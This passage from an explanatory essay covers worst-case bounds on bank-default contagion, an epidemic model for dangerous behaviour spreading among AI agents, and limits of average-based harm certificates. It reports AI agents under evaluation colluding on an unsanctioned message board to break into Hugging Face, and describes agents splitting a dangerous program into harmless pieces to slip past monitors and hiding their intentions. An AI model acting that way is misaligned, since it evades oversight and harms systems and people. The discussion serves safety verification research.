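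This removes the earlier difficulty, where ten banks near default produced 1,024 combinations of failures. Given a range for each bank's outside assets, the verifier needs to run only the case in which all ten banks' outside assets are at their lowest. Any bank that survives that case survives every other case.

Suppose three banks each owe $100 million. A owes it to B, B to C, and C to its depositors. B and C have outside assets of $20 million each, and A has between $60 million and $110 million. In the worst case, A pays $60 million, so B has $80 million and pays all of it, and C has exactly $100 million for its depositors. This proves, without any assumption about what depositors or bankers want, that the depositors get their money.

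This follows from an accounting identity. Payments between banks only move money within the network, so people outside it lose exactly as much as the outside assets fall in value. If A's assets fall from $110 million to $60 million, the shareholders of A, B and C lose $10 million, $20 million and $20 million, a total of $50 million.

In 2015, Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young used this kind of reasoning to bound contagion without knowing who lends to whom. Suppose a bank has outside assets c and net worth w, and owes a share q of its debts to other banks. Its outside assets cannot lose more than their whole value, and its own shareholders absorb the first w. At most

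q(c − w)

can reach the other banks, directly or through a chain. If a group of banks has more net worth than that in total, this bank's losses cannot make all of them fail. With c at $100 billion, w at $5 billion and q at 20 per cent, the limit is $19 billion. Four other banks worth $5 billion each therefore cannot all fail because of it, although three of them might.

The bound assumes very little, but it covers only losses that spread through unpaid debts. Suppose legal fees and hasty sales use up a tenth of whatever a failed bank has. In the worst case for the three banks, A pays $54 million, B pays $66.6 million and C has $77.9 million for its depositors. The depositors lose $22 million, whereas without these costs they would lose nothing. The verifier can still use the worst-case run if the costs are known, but the identity no longer holds.

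Panicked selling is a bigger omission. When one bank sells its assets cheaply, the market value of similar assets falls, so banks can fail together even if they owe each other nothing. To include this, the verifier has to bound how far prices fall, which again requires a model of buyers' behavior. Withdrawals are easier to bound because customers cannot take out more than they have deposited, but a bank that kept enough cash to cover that worst case could not lend any of the deposits.

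### Whether dangerous behaviour spreads

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and most of those active there joined the attack. The paper compares this to the spread of a disease, with the behaviour passing from agent to agent through messages. Because it is so hard to prove that dangerous behaviour will never appear, the paper suggests asking whether the behaviour dies out or reaches most of the system.

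In the simplest model of an epidemic, each agent that takes up the behaviour passes it on to R others on average. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an expected total of

1/(1 − R)

agents, however large the population is. If R is above 1, the behaviour may still die out early by luck. Otherwise, in a large and well-mixed population, it reaches a share s that satisfies

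s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

| R | Typical extent of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 agents |
| 0.9 | 10 agents |
| 0.99 | 100 agents |
| 1.5 | 58 per cent of all agents |
| 2 | 80 per cent of all agents |

A verifier can check that R stays below 1 using only upper limits on how agents influence one another, without predicting what any of them will do. With several kinds of agent, a matrix K lists how many agents of each kind one agent of a given kind converts on average, and the outbreak dies out if K's spectral radius is below 1. K has no negative entries, so overestimating an entry can't make the test easier to pass.

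Those limits are hard to establish, though. A message board lets one post reach every agent at once, so in the worst case R is the size of the population minus one. Agents can also deliberately rewrite a message until it persuades others, whereas a virus changes much more slowly, through undirected mutation. A test that starts with one misbehaving agent may mislead. If each agent misbehaves only after seeing two others do so, the behaviour never spreads from one agent but could spread from two to all the rest.

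Measured averages can also hide dangerous combinations. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* describes senders that each transmit a different number and receivers that each run a dangerous program if they get one particular number. Each sender or receiver is harmless alone. With 1,000 of each, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are dangerous, so a randomly chosen pair would look safe 99.9 per cent of the time. Several agents can also run a dangerous program in pieces that are each harmless, in which case a monitor that counts misbehaving agents would find none.

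The proposal is presented as a possible near-term metric rather than a proper solution, with the caveat that in the long run it may favour agents that hide their intentions. For example, an AI company that shut down every population with visible outbreaks would keep the populations whose outbreaks it could not see.

### Harms inside the totals

A behaviour that reaches ten agents in a thousand counts as having died out by this standard, but ten agents may be enough to break into a hospital's computers, and one person may be enough to release a pathogen. If a certificate proves that an action seriously harms at most 0.1 per cent of a million people, 1,000 people could still be seriously harmed. To rule out even one victim, the limit must be below one in a million, and no estimate of an average from social data is nearly that precise.

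Totals and averages also leave out who bears a loss. Average income can rise while a region loses its only employer, and a $50 million loss could be split among the three banks' shareholders in many ways. Long-run averages also leave out when a loss happens. A finite famine does not change an average over unlimited time, and neither do the deaths it causes if the specification measures only the price of food.

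Even a very tight bound on a quantity can leave open which side of a threshold it will fall on. Suppose a million people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either of two candidates. Each candidate's share will almost certainly be between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, but this range is no help in predicting who will win.

A designer can protect smaller groups by certifying a separate average for each. But these averages become less predictable as the groups shrink. With independent yes-or-no choices, the standard deviation of the average can be 0.0005 for a million people, 0.05 for a hundred and 0.5 for one person.
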